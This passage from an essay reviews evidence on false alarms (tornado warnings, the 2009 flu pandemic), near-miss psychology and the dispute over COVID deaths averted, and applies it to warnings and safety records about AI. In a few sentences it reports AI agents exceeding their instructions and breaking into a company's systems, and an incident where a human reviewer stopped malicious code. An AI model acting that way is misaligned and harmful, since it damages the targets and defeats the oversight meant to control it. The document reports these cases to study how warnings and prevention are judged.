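Compliance is how often students made the choice the program recommended, divided by how often students without the program made the same choice. A score of 1.17 means students with the program made that choice 17% more often.

Trust rose as false alarms fell, but only by 0.43 points between the group with the most false alarms and the group with the fewest, a little under half a standard deviation. Despite their greater trust, students with the fewest false alarms made the choices the program advised no more often than students who never saw the advice. They had good reason to ignore it, because it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

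Even at the best threshold, 64% of the alarms were false. Katja Grace's calculation about wolves likewise shows that someone who gives good advice about a serious danger may still be wrong most of the time.

Telling students the chance of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms. Among those whose program used the 20% threshold, adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. Trust also rose, though possibly by chance. Raising the threshold to 30% without giving the probability had no clear effect on any of these. Later experiments with a similar game also found that false alarms made people less likely to follow an instruction that gave no probability, and that this decline was smaller when the instruction included one.

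All four programs gave more false alarms than correct ones, so the experiment can't show how people treat a warner who is usually right. The students also saw the result of every warning immediately, which rarely happens outside a laboratory.

### False alarms in tornado country

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found the most serious harm from false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), they used records of American tornadoes from 1986 onwards and found that similar storms killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%, after allowing for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of the warning.

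Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, however, and had no direct evidence of why people died. Residents may have ignored the sirens because of earlier false alarms. Some places may also have storms that are hard to forecast and hard to see coming, which would raise both false alarms and deaths.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done when warned. They completed 804 telephone interviews within a few weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted on the warning. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

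Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence that false alarms change protective behaviour, but they urged readers to treat it with significant caution. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and the simple correlation between false alarms and sheltering was weak, at −0.2.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, then failed to find the effect in a much larger sample. They ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most Americans. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents had taken action after a warning. Contrary to the cry-wolf effect, people who perceived a higher false-alarm ratio were more likely to have taken action, with the odds rising by about 8% for every ten percentage points.

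### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement arises partly because people don't know how many false alarms they have had. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, when the true average was about 87%, and their estimates had almost no correlation with the true ratios. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65% of people rated local false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale where 1 meant "never", though the actual false alarm ratio in most areas was above 50%. Everyone hears about a warning through sirens and broadcasts, but the weather service has no procedure for telling them afterwards that it was false.

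People also mean different things by "false alarm." When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of an event that didn't happen, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, including some who thought forecasters had lied. A few said that tornado warnings are never false alarms.

So asking people about false alarms measures something different from counting them. Their answers may partly reflect trust they already had, since Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters reported fewer false alarms. The answers may also reflect attention, because someone who follows every warning closely will notice more false alarms and may also be quicker to shelter. That could explain Lim and colleagues' odd result. Jauernic and van den Broeke found the opposite in a 2017 study, where people who perceived more false alarms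 were less likely to seek shelter.

It is harder to explain how the true ratio could affect people who don't know it. They may have become used to staying put after false alarms without counting them. Or counties with many false alarms may differ from others in some way that Trainor and colleagues didn't measure.

Lim and colleagues could also have missed a real effect, because their counties averaged only 12 or 13 warnings over five years. A county with 12 warnings and one tornado has a false alarm ratio of 92%, and a second tornado lowers it to 83%. Much of the variation between counties was therefore luck, and almost a third of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Such noisy measurements tend to hide an effect, so the survey is better evidence that false alarms don't cause widespread defiance than that they have no effect.

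What people say about trust is a poor guide to what they do. When Lim and colleagues asked people about an imaginary false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of it. Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. Hurricane studies give some support to the stated willingness to heed the next warning, since most people who evacuate unnecessarily say or show that they will evacuate again.

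Together, the weather studies suggest that false alarms do some damage, mostly by making people a little slower to act. They don't support the fable, in which the whole village stops responding after a few mistakes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have nevertheless raised their threshold for issuing warnings. As a result, they issue fewer false alarms, but they also miss some tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

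### The 2009 influenza pandemic

The 2009 influenza pandemic is more like the AI case than a tornado is. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued a rare warning that cost governments a lot of money, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating to help an industry.

WHO declared on 11 June 2009 that a new H1N1 virus, widely called swine flu, had caused a pandemic. Governments bought huge quantities of vaccine, much of which went unused. France alone ordered 94 million doses. When WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, far fewer than planners had assumed for a severe pandemic.

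The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe concluded in June 2010 that the response had wasted large sums of public money and caused unjustified fear. The same month, an investigation in the BMJ, a medical journal, reported that some scientists who advised WHO on pandemic planning had also done paid work for drug companies, and that WHO hadn't publicly disclosed this. Critics also noticed that shortly before the declaration, WHO had removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website.

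WHO appointed an outside committee, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, to review its conduct. The committee's 2011 report found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and for failing to describe the pandemic's severity clearly. People who already distrusted WHO were unlikely to be satisfied by an inquiry that WHO had commissioned, but the committee's criticisms of WHO make the report more credible.

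A pandemic did occur, so the warning was not a false alarm. Laboratories test only a small share of the people who die of influenza, and in 2012 researchers led by Fatimah Dawood estimated the true first-year toll at between about 150,000 and 575,000 deaths. On the day it declared the pandemic, WHO said it expected moderate severity, at least at first. But many governments put into effect plans they had written for a much deadlier virus. Vaccination explains little of the low toll, because in many countries the vaccine arrived too late to protect most people from the main wave.

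Public trust fell afterwards, at least where researchers measured it. Adrian Bangerter and colleagues surveyed 602 Swiss residents in spring 2009 and the same people a year later, and found that trust had declined in almost all the institutions they asked about. In France, the share of adults unfavourable to vaccination in general rose from under 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010.

Neither result shows that people were reacting to a warning that seemed false. Many Swiss respondents and many people in France worried about the vaccine's side effects, and the French vaccination campaign was also unpopular because of how the government ran it. The first Swiss survey took place as the outbreak began, when trust in public institutions may have been unusually high. There is also no country that had the same pandemic without the alarm to use as a comparison.

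Criticism can also change how the warner behaves next time. WHO took until August 2014 to declare the Ebola outbreak in West Africa an international emergency, more than four months after Guinea reported it. Some observers thought officials hesitated partly because of criticism they had received over H1N1. If so, the apparent false alarm harmed even people who had never lost trust in WHO. However, WHO also had political and economic reasons to hesitate, and nobody can measure how much each reason contributed.

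### Have AI safety experts lost credibility?

In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI risk, worried that efforts to alert the public had succeeded too soon. Leading scientists and politicians had begun to speak openly about human extinction. He thought AI capable of causing it was probably more than ten years away, and that in the meantime people would see the technology's benefits and some harms well short of catastrophe. He feared that by 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly, just as the most dangerous period was beginning and experts most needed politicians to listen.

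Some readers replied that AI would keep producing impressive and disturbing results, so people would be unlikely to think the warnings had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Others thought that if AI brought large benefits and no disaster, its supporters would certainly accuse the experts of crying wolf. Later events give some support to both replies. AI agents have broken into a real company's systems, which makes it hard to call the subject silly, but prominent people have still made that accusation.

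Kevin Roose, a technology journalist at the New York Times, went further than Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had described something that might happen. At a conference in December 2024, Roose said that AI safety advocates already had a "crying wolf problem", and that people were starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". He gave no figures, and Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who searched for the failed predictions, doubted that this was happening nearly as much as he implied.

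The accusation became more common after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The model disappointed many people who had expected a large step towards AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, joined David Sacks in declaring the experts wrong, calling the idea of imminent AGI "harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

*The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of an MIT Technology Review feature, draws on interviews with 20 people who study or promote AI safety. It describes them as on the defensive but still committed. Most said they now expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later than they had before. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, thought AI policy was getting worse. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern had never depended on AGI being close.

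These interviews show only how the people giving the warnings felt, so they can't show how much anyone else trusted them. The evidence from politics is mixed. Krishnan and Sacks opposed strict regulation and had worked as technology investors, so their remarks don't show that GPT-5 changed their minds. The same article notes that California had passed its first major AI safety law, SB 53, and that some members of Congress had taken a new interest in the risks of AGI.

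GPT-5 is also an odd example of a false alarm, since OpenAI's chief executive had done as much as anyone to raise expectations of it. A disappointing model is evidence against forecasts of rapid progress but not against the danger itself, though a listener who remembers only that "the AI people" were wrong may not make that distinction.

Surveys don't show the public losing its concern about AI. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asks Americans whether they feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. The share who said they did rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in June 2025. If many people had decided that the warnings of 2023 were false, that figure should probably have fallen. But the question covers all kinds of concern, including lost jobs and fake videos, and the June 2025 survey came two months before GPT-5 was released.

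In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, and especially doubted that AI scientists were careful about unintended consequences. Such distrust of the people who build AI could make someone more willing to believe a warning about it.

No published survey seems to have measured trust in AI safety experts before and after one of their warnings appeared to fail. Any claim about whether false alarms have damaged their credibility is therefore untested. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by showing one group an accurate account of the GPT-2 warning and what followed, showing another group nothing, and asking both how they would respond to a new warning.

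### From tornadoes to AI

Tornado forecasters can regain trust after false alarms when a tornado they warned about comes, an opportunity AI safety experts mostly lack. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be competent, with 30% of alarms coming true, or careless, with 5% coming true. Five false alarms in a row lower the chance that the warner is competent to about 18%, and one correct alarm then raises it to 57%.

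Correct alarms can restore trust, which may be one reason people still heed tornado warnings despite a false-alarm ratio of 75%. Most of Trainor and colleagues' respondents had recently had a tornado in their county, which could help explain why they remembered so few false alarms. An expert who warns only of extinction can never regain trust this way, but experts who also warn about smaller harms can. For example, those who had said that AI agents would exceed their instructions were proved right when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

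A failed AI warning could also damage trust more than a failed tornado warning, because people are less sure that the danger exists. People in Oklahoma know that tornadoes are real, so a false alarm makes them doubt only the forecast. After a failed AI warning, listeners may reasonably question the forecast, the expert and the danger itself.

Responding to a tornado warning is also easier than responding to an AI warning. Sheltering takes perhaps half an hour, and people are relieved when nothing happens. Delaying an AI model reduces a company's revenue and keeps a useful product from its customers, and both may feel resentment instead of relief. Many people also suspect AI companies of profiting from fear, as critics suspected WHO's advisers in 2009, while few suspect weather forecasters of profiting from tornadoes. The influenza case is therefore probably the better guide to how the public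 would react to a costly AI warning that seemed to be a false alarm, although it is a single case and its evidence on trust is weaker.

Other differences favour AI safety experts. They issue fewer warnings about specific events than forecasters do, so the public has less chance to get used to ignoring them. They also direct many of their warnings at officials and companies, who can read the evidence and ask questions before deciding, while a family that hears a siren has a few minutes to act.

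The most useful laboratory finding for AI is probably that people respond better to warnings that include a probability. In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly urged experts to tell the public that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it might well take more than a decade. But LeClerc and Joslyn's students received probabilities that matched how often the roads froze, and they could check them night after night. Forecasts of extinction from AI range from less than 1% to near-certainty, and listeners have no comparable way to tell which to trust.

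## Do people give credit for harm that was prevented?

A sound record of what a safeguard prevented can offset the prevention paradox only if it changes people's minds. Nobody seems to have tested whether such records do this for AI, so the evidence comes from elections, hurricanes, vaccines and COVID-19. It suggests that people like prevention more than politicians assume but rarely reward it in practice. It also suggests that some accurate accounts of a narrow escape make people less careful.

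### Voters and disaster spending

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra asked whether American voters reward a president's party for preparing for disasters. They compared the party's vote share in about 3,100 counties, in each of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, with federal disaster spending in those counties over the previous three years. They separated relief, such as compensating farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. They followed the same counties over time and allowed for national swings, so that they weren't simply comparing rich places with poor ones.

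Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The same increase in preparedness spending produced no detectable gain, and the margin of error allows for one of at most about 0.1 points.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness reduced damage by about $7 over the next four years and by about $15 in the long run. These estimates are uncertain, and the standard error of the four-year figure implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13. The government was spending about $16 on relief for every dollar it spent on preparedness.

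Healy and Malhotra consider the prevention paradox as one explanation. Voters can see a relief cheque, but they can't see what a storm would have done without the flood defences. However, another of their results suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When they divided relief into payments to individuals and spending on shared needs, such as clearing debris, only the payments to individuals won votes, even though people can see that a road is clear again without imagining a counterfactual. Voters may therefore have ignored preparedness partly because it didn't pay them directly, which is also true of most AI safeguards.

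Delay doesn't explain the result well either, because voters gave no reward even for preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they couldn't test the simplest explanation, that most voters never heard about the spending.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would do the reverse. Most Republicans, most people with little trust in government and most people who saw no need to rely on experts also put prevention first. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, gave similar results.

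Respondents also rated an imaginary governor seeking re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, and in others had refused to. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

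People can be generous towards an imaginary governor, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, legislators in American states put 11 disaster prevention measures to voters in general elections. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislators put to them in this way. Eleven votes are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, but the result would be surprising if voters were hostile to it.

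The two studies are compatible, because Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted with whatever they happened to know, while Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had done. If this information explains the different results, publicity could help politicians get credit for prevention. But Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicise their preparations.

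But nobody in the governor experiment learned whether the spending had worked. Someone could support a governor who builds a flood barrier and still call it a waste after ten years without a flood. Only credit given afterwards, not approval beforehand, would offset the prevention paradox.

Two older results that Gilens and colleagues review come closer to measuring whether people give credit for prevention. In one survey, more than 60% of respondents supported spending between $2 million and $14 million on a dam that would avoid $20 million of flood damage. They were willing to act on an estimate of avoidable loss, but the researchers supplied that estimate and nobody disputed it. The other result comes from a large city that had a severe flood shortly before a mayoral election. Residents' opinion of how well policy had prepared their neighbourhood was linked to whether they opposed the mayor.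 Voters may therefore judge preparation once a disaster has tested it, which is little help to anyone whose preparation prevents the disaster entirely.

### "It didn't happen" and "it almost happened"

Near misses look like an ideal way to make an invisible danger visible. Psychologists have found that they can do the opposite.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who ran the main experiments, define a near miss as an escape that depended on chance, which is narrower than the definition most safety engineers use. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), they give the example of a leak that doesn't explode because nobody happens to be welding nearby.

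In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people who read about an earlier near miss were less likely to say they would buy flood insurance. In a second study, the researchers varied the stated chance of hurricane damage and asked people whether they would evacuate. Near-miss information still had a strong effect. The earlier escape had been luck, and the stated odds already described the danger, so the escape was no good reason to stay home.

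Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that specialists in risk and natural disasters also made this mistake, choosing less insurance after a near miss, and that some participants chose none.

The 2012 experiments tested whether describing an earlier escape differently would change people's decisions. Participants faced situations such as a hurricane approaching their home or threatening a planned Caribbean cruise. When they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimated the danger and took more risks. This effect disappeared when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A description could convey this by mentioning that a tree fell where somebody had been standing a minute earlier.

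Emphasising how close a near miss came to disaster seems to lead people to take more precautions than a reassuring account does, but not clearly more than if nobody had mentioned the near miss. According to the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman in *Interpreting near misses* (2014), people who hear the alarming version are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear nothing. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley likewise found that a harmless near miss reduced precaution compared with either a near miss that included signs of harm or no information.

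In *Close encounters*, Dillon attributes this to how dangerous the event feels, since people don't seem to revise their estimate of its probability. In her 2015 experiments with colleagues, people who read about a harmless escape became more optimistic in general, but their appetite for risk stayed the same.

Outside the laboratory, however, finding a near miss reassuring can be reasonable. Sandman explains that it depends on whether people know how often near misses turn into accidents. The annual risk is roughly

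accidents per year = near misses per year × share of dangerous events that become accidents.

Suppose engineers know from long experience that one dangerous event in 100 ends in an explosion. If the number of such events at their plant rises from 10 a year to 40, the chance of at least one explosion in a year rises from about 10% to about 33%, so more near misses are a warning. But if nobody has any idea how often dangerous events end in explosions, 40 near misses are evidence that the plant's defences work. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next dangerous event ends in an explosion is one in two before anyone has seen such an event, but only one in 42 after 40 of them have passed without an explosion.

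AI is closer to the second situation. Nobody knows how many unsanctioned actions by AI agents it takes to produce one disaster, or whether the worst disasters would begin that way. The first few reports should still worry people who had assumed agents never do such things. After hundreds of reports without serious harm, a reader could reasonably start to worry less, unless the agents were becoming more capable or people were giving them more access.

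A report based on AISI's account of its July 2026 incident could accurately stress either that a human reviewer stopped the malicious code or that only one person's refusal kept it out. If the hurricane results carry over to AI, the first description would earn the reviewer some credit but might leave readers less worried, while the second would keep them more worried but give them less reason to trust the safeguards.

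This creates an awkward choice for anyone who wants both credit for prevention and continued support for the safeguard that achieved it. The honest solution is to include both facts and say how much luck was involved. An escape that depended on a well-tested filter shouldn't be described as "dumb luck" just because that makes a better warning.

### Showing people what was averted

Very few experiments seem to have given people an estimate of the deaths or losses that a past measure prevented and then tested how much they trusted the people responsible, though several come close.

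In 2020, the economists Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele tested whether people could work out how many infections a measure would avoid. Most participants drastically underestimated the number because they underestimated how quickly an epidemic grows. If 1,000 cases double every three days, there are 1,024,000 after 30 days. If distancing lengthens the doubling time to six days, there are only 32,000. Halving the speed of growth therefore avoids 97% of the cases.

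Schonger and Sele found that when they described the benefit as time gained, the median participant judged it correctly. In the example above, distancing delays the millionth case by 30 days, from day 30 to day 60, which is much easier to grasp than 992,000 avoided infections. In separate experiments, also from 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that correcting Americans' mistaken ideas about how the virus spreads increased their support for social distancing.

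Vaccination is a more discouraging example. In a trial of 1,759 American parents published in 2014, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested whether reminding parents what a disease does would ease their doubts about the vaccine. Some read about the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella, some saw pictures of sick children, and some read a mother's account of a baby who almost died of measles. None of the messages made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child. The pictures even increased the belief that vaccines cause autism, and the mother's story increased the belief that they have serious side effects.

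A year later, Zachary Horne and colleagues reported a better result from an experiment with 315 adults. One group saw a mother's story, photographs and warnings about the diseases, and their attitudes to vaccination improved more than those of a group who saw an attempt to debunk the link with autism. Horne and colleagues combined the messages and measured general attitudes, whereas Nyhan and colleagues tested the messages separately and asked parents what they intended to do. A message can easily improve people's opinion of a vaccine without changing whether they would use it.

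In neither trial were people told how many deaths vaccination had already prevented. Together, the trials show that making a prevented harm vivid does not reliably persuade people and can backfire with those who already distrust the safeguard.

### The dispute over three million deaths

In June 2020, Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London published the kind of estimate that these experiments left out. They calculated in Nature that measures against COVID-19 had averted about 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million) in 11 European countries by 4 May. Neil Ferguson, whose projection had helped bring about Britain's lockdown three months earlier, was a co-author.

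They began with recorded deaths, because testing had missed most infections. From the share of infected people who die and the usual delay between infection and death, they worked backwards to estimate how many people had caught the virus each day. This allowed them to estimate R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. They assumed that R started at a fixed level in each country, R₀, and fell only when the government introduced a measure:

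R = R₀ × e^(−total effect of the measures in force).

The measures included closing schools, banning public events and ordering a lockdown. Flaxman and colleagues fitted the measures' effects to deaths in all 11 countries, and estimated that lockdown alone cut transmission by 81%. They then reran the model with R held at R₀, its value before the measures, and subtracted the deaths with the measures from the deaths without them.

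The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that R fell only when governments acted. If frightened people had started staying at home a few days before a lockdown, the calculation would have attributed the resulting fall in infections to a government measure. People did change their behaviour without orders. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that visits to US businesses fell by 60 percentage points in spring 2020, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points.

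Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that R would have fallen somewhat without government action, so their estimate is too high in this respect. They also noted that they hadn't counted extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, which would make it too low.

A simple calculation shows how much voluntary caution could matter. In the most basic model of an epidemic, the share z of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

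z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

The table applies this to 375 million people, about the population of the 11 countries, and assumes that 0.9% of those infected die.

| R without government measures | Share eventually infected | Eventual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 98% | 3.3 million |
| 2.5 | 89% | 3.0 million |
| 1.5 | 58% | 2.0 million |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.6 million |

An R of 3.8 is close to Flaxman and colleagues' average for the start of the epidemic. With R that high, only very strong voluntary caution would have made the danger small. But even moderate caution would have slowed the epidemic and delayed many deaths until after 4 May, so the estimate of deaths averted by that date depends heavily on a guess about how people would have behaved.

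Kristian Soltesz and colleagues published a different criticism in Nature that December. They reran Flaxman and colleagues' code and concluded that the model couldn't reliably separate the effects of individual measures, many of which governments had introduced within days of one another. The most striking case was Sweden, which never ordered a lockdown but whose epidemic also slowed. Because Flaxman and colleagues had allowed the effect of the last measure to vary between countries, Sweden's ban on public events appeared to have a very large effect, although similar bans appeared to do little elsewhere.

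Soltesz and colleagues wrote that the measures had "indisputably contributed" to reducing the spread of the virus. In their reply, Flaxman and colleagues stood by their finding that lockdown had a large effect and reported that other versions of the model also showed this.

In 2021 a group that included John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist and prominent critic of lockdowns, compared this model with another from the Imperial team, in which R depended on how much people moved around. In the second model, lockdown had little or no benefit because R had usually fallen a long way before lockdown began. The group called the claimed benefits "grossly exaggerated".

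The critics argued more convincingly about how to divide the credit than about whether any was due. Given the epidemic's growth in early March 2020, it is hard to believe that it would have stopped by itself if everyone had carried on as normal. It is still unclear how much of the change came from orders and how much from fear, and a total of 3.1 million lives saved doesn't separate the two. A headline saying that lockdowns saved three million lives gives all the credit to one measure and assumes that, without it, nobody would have reacted to the deaths around them.

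The estimate therefore did not settle the dispute. People who already trusted the Imperial team could cite it as proof that the warning had been right, and people who distrusted the team could attack its new model. The ozone simulations are easier to defend because scientists measured each step from CFCs to ozone loss, whereas nobody could measure how Europeans would have behaved without orders.

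### What this implies for records about AI

AI developers and institutes should report what they measured first and keep any estimate of the total harm prevented separate. An outsider can repeat a test with the safeguards off and check the success rates, but a claim such as "Our filter prevented 10,000 attacks" also depends on assumptions about what criminals would have done. A developer that publishes such a total should show how it changes under different assumptions and say which other safeguards might deserve some of the credit.

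Time gained may be a better measure than harm averted for some AI safeguards. Anthropic can't show how many attacks it prevented by restricting Claude Mythos, but it can show how long defenders had access before the public could use a comparable model. Critics could check those dates, and Schonger and Sele's result suggests that people would understand time gained more easily. The time is valuable only if defenders use it, so the record should also include how many flaws they repaired.

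The surveys of voters suggest that the general public is a more promising audience than many officials believe. Even people with little trust in government or experts put disaster prevention first, so there is no reason to assume they can't be persuaded. But the surveys concern floods and epidemics, which everyone accepts are real. Many people doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the vaccine trials suggest that vivid stories are a poor way to persuade doubters. Safety engineers and regulators may get more from a log of near misses, because they are better placed to learn how often such events lead to harm. They still need a record of how much luck was involved, since risk specialists made the same mistake about hurricanes as everyone else.

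A company's own staff also hear its claims about prevented harm. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. A developer that announces a blocked attack as a success could persuade its own engineers that nothing needs fixing.

None of these experiments compared sources, so the evidence for independent records is indirect. The Imperial team estimated the benefit of a policy that its own projection had encouraged, and an AI developer that estimates what its filters prevented also has products to sell. An outside evaluator could remove one reason for dismissing the estimate, though it wouldn't end the argument. Publishing the method also helps. Soltesz and colleagues could test the COVID-19 model because the Imperial team had released its code, and the exchange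 showed that both sides agreed the measures had slowed the virus.

For AI, almost all of this is untested. An experiment could describe the same incident in several versions. One would say that a safeguard worked, another that the attack almost succeeded, and a third would add an estimate of the damage averted. Researchers could tell half the participants that the report came from the developer and the other half that it came from a body such as AISI. They would need to measure trust in the source, belief in the danger and willingness to pay for the safeguard separately, because a message that raises trust could easily lower the other two.
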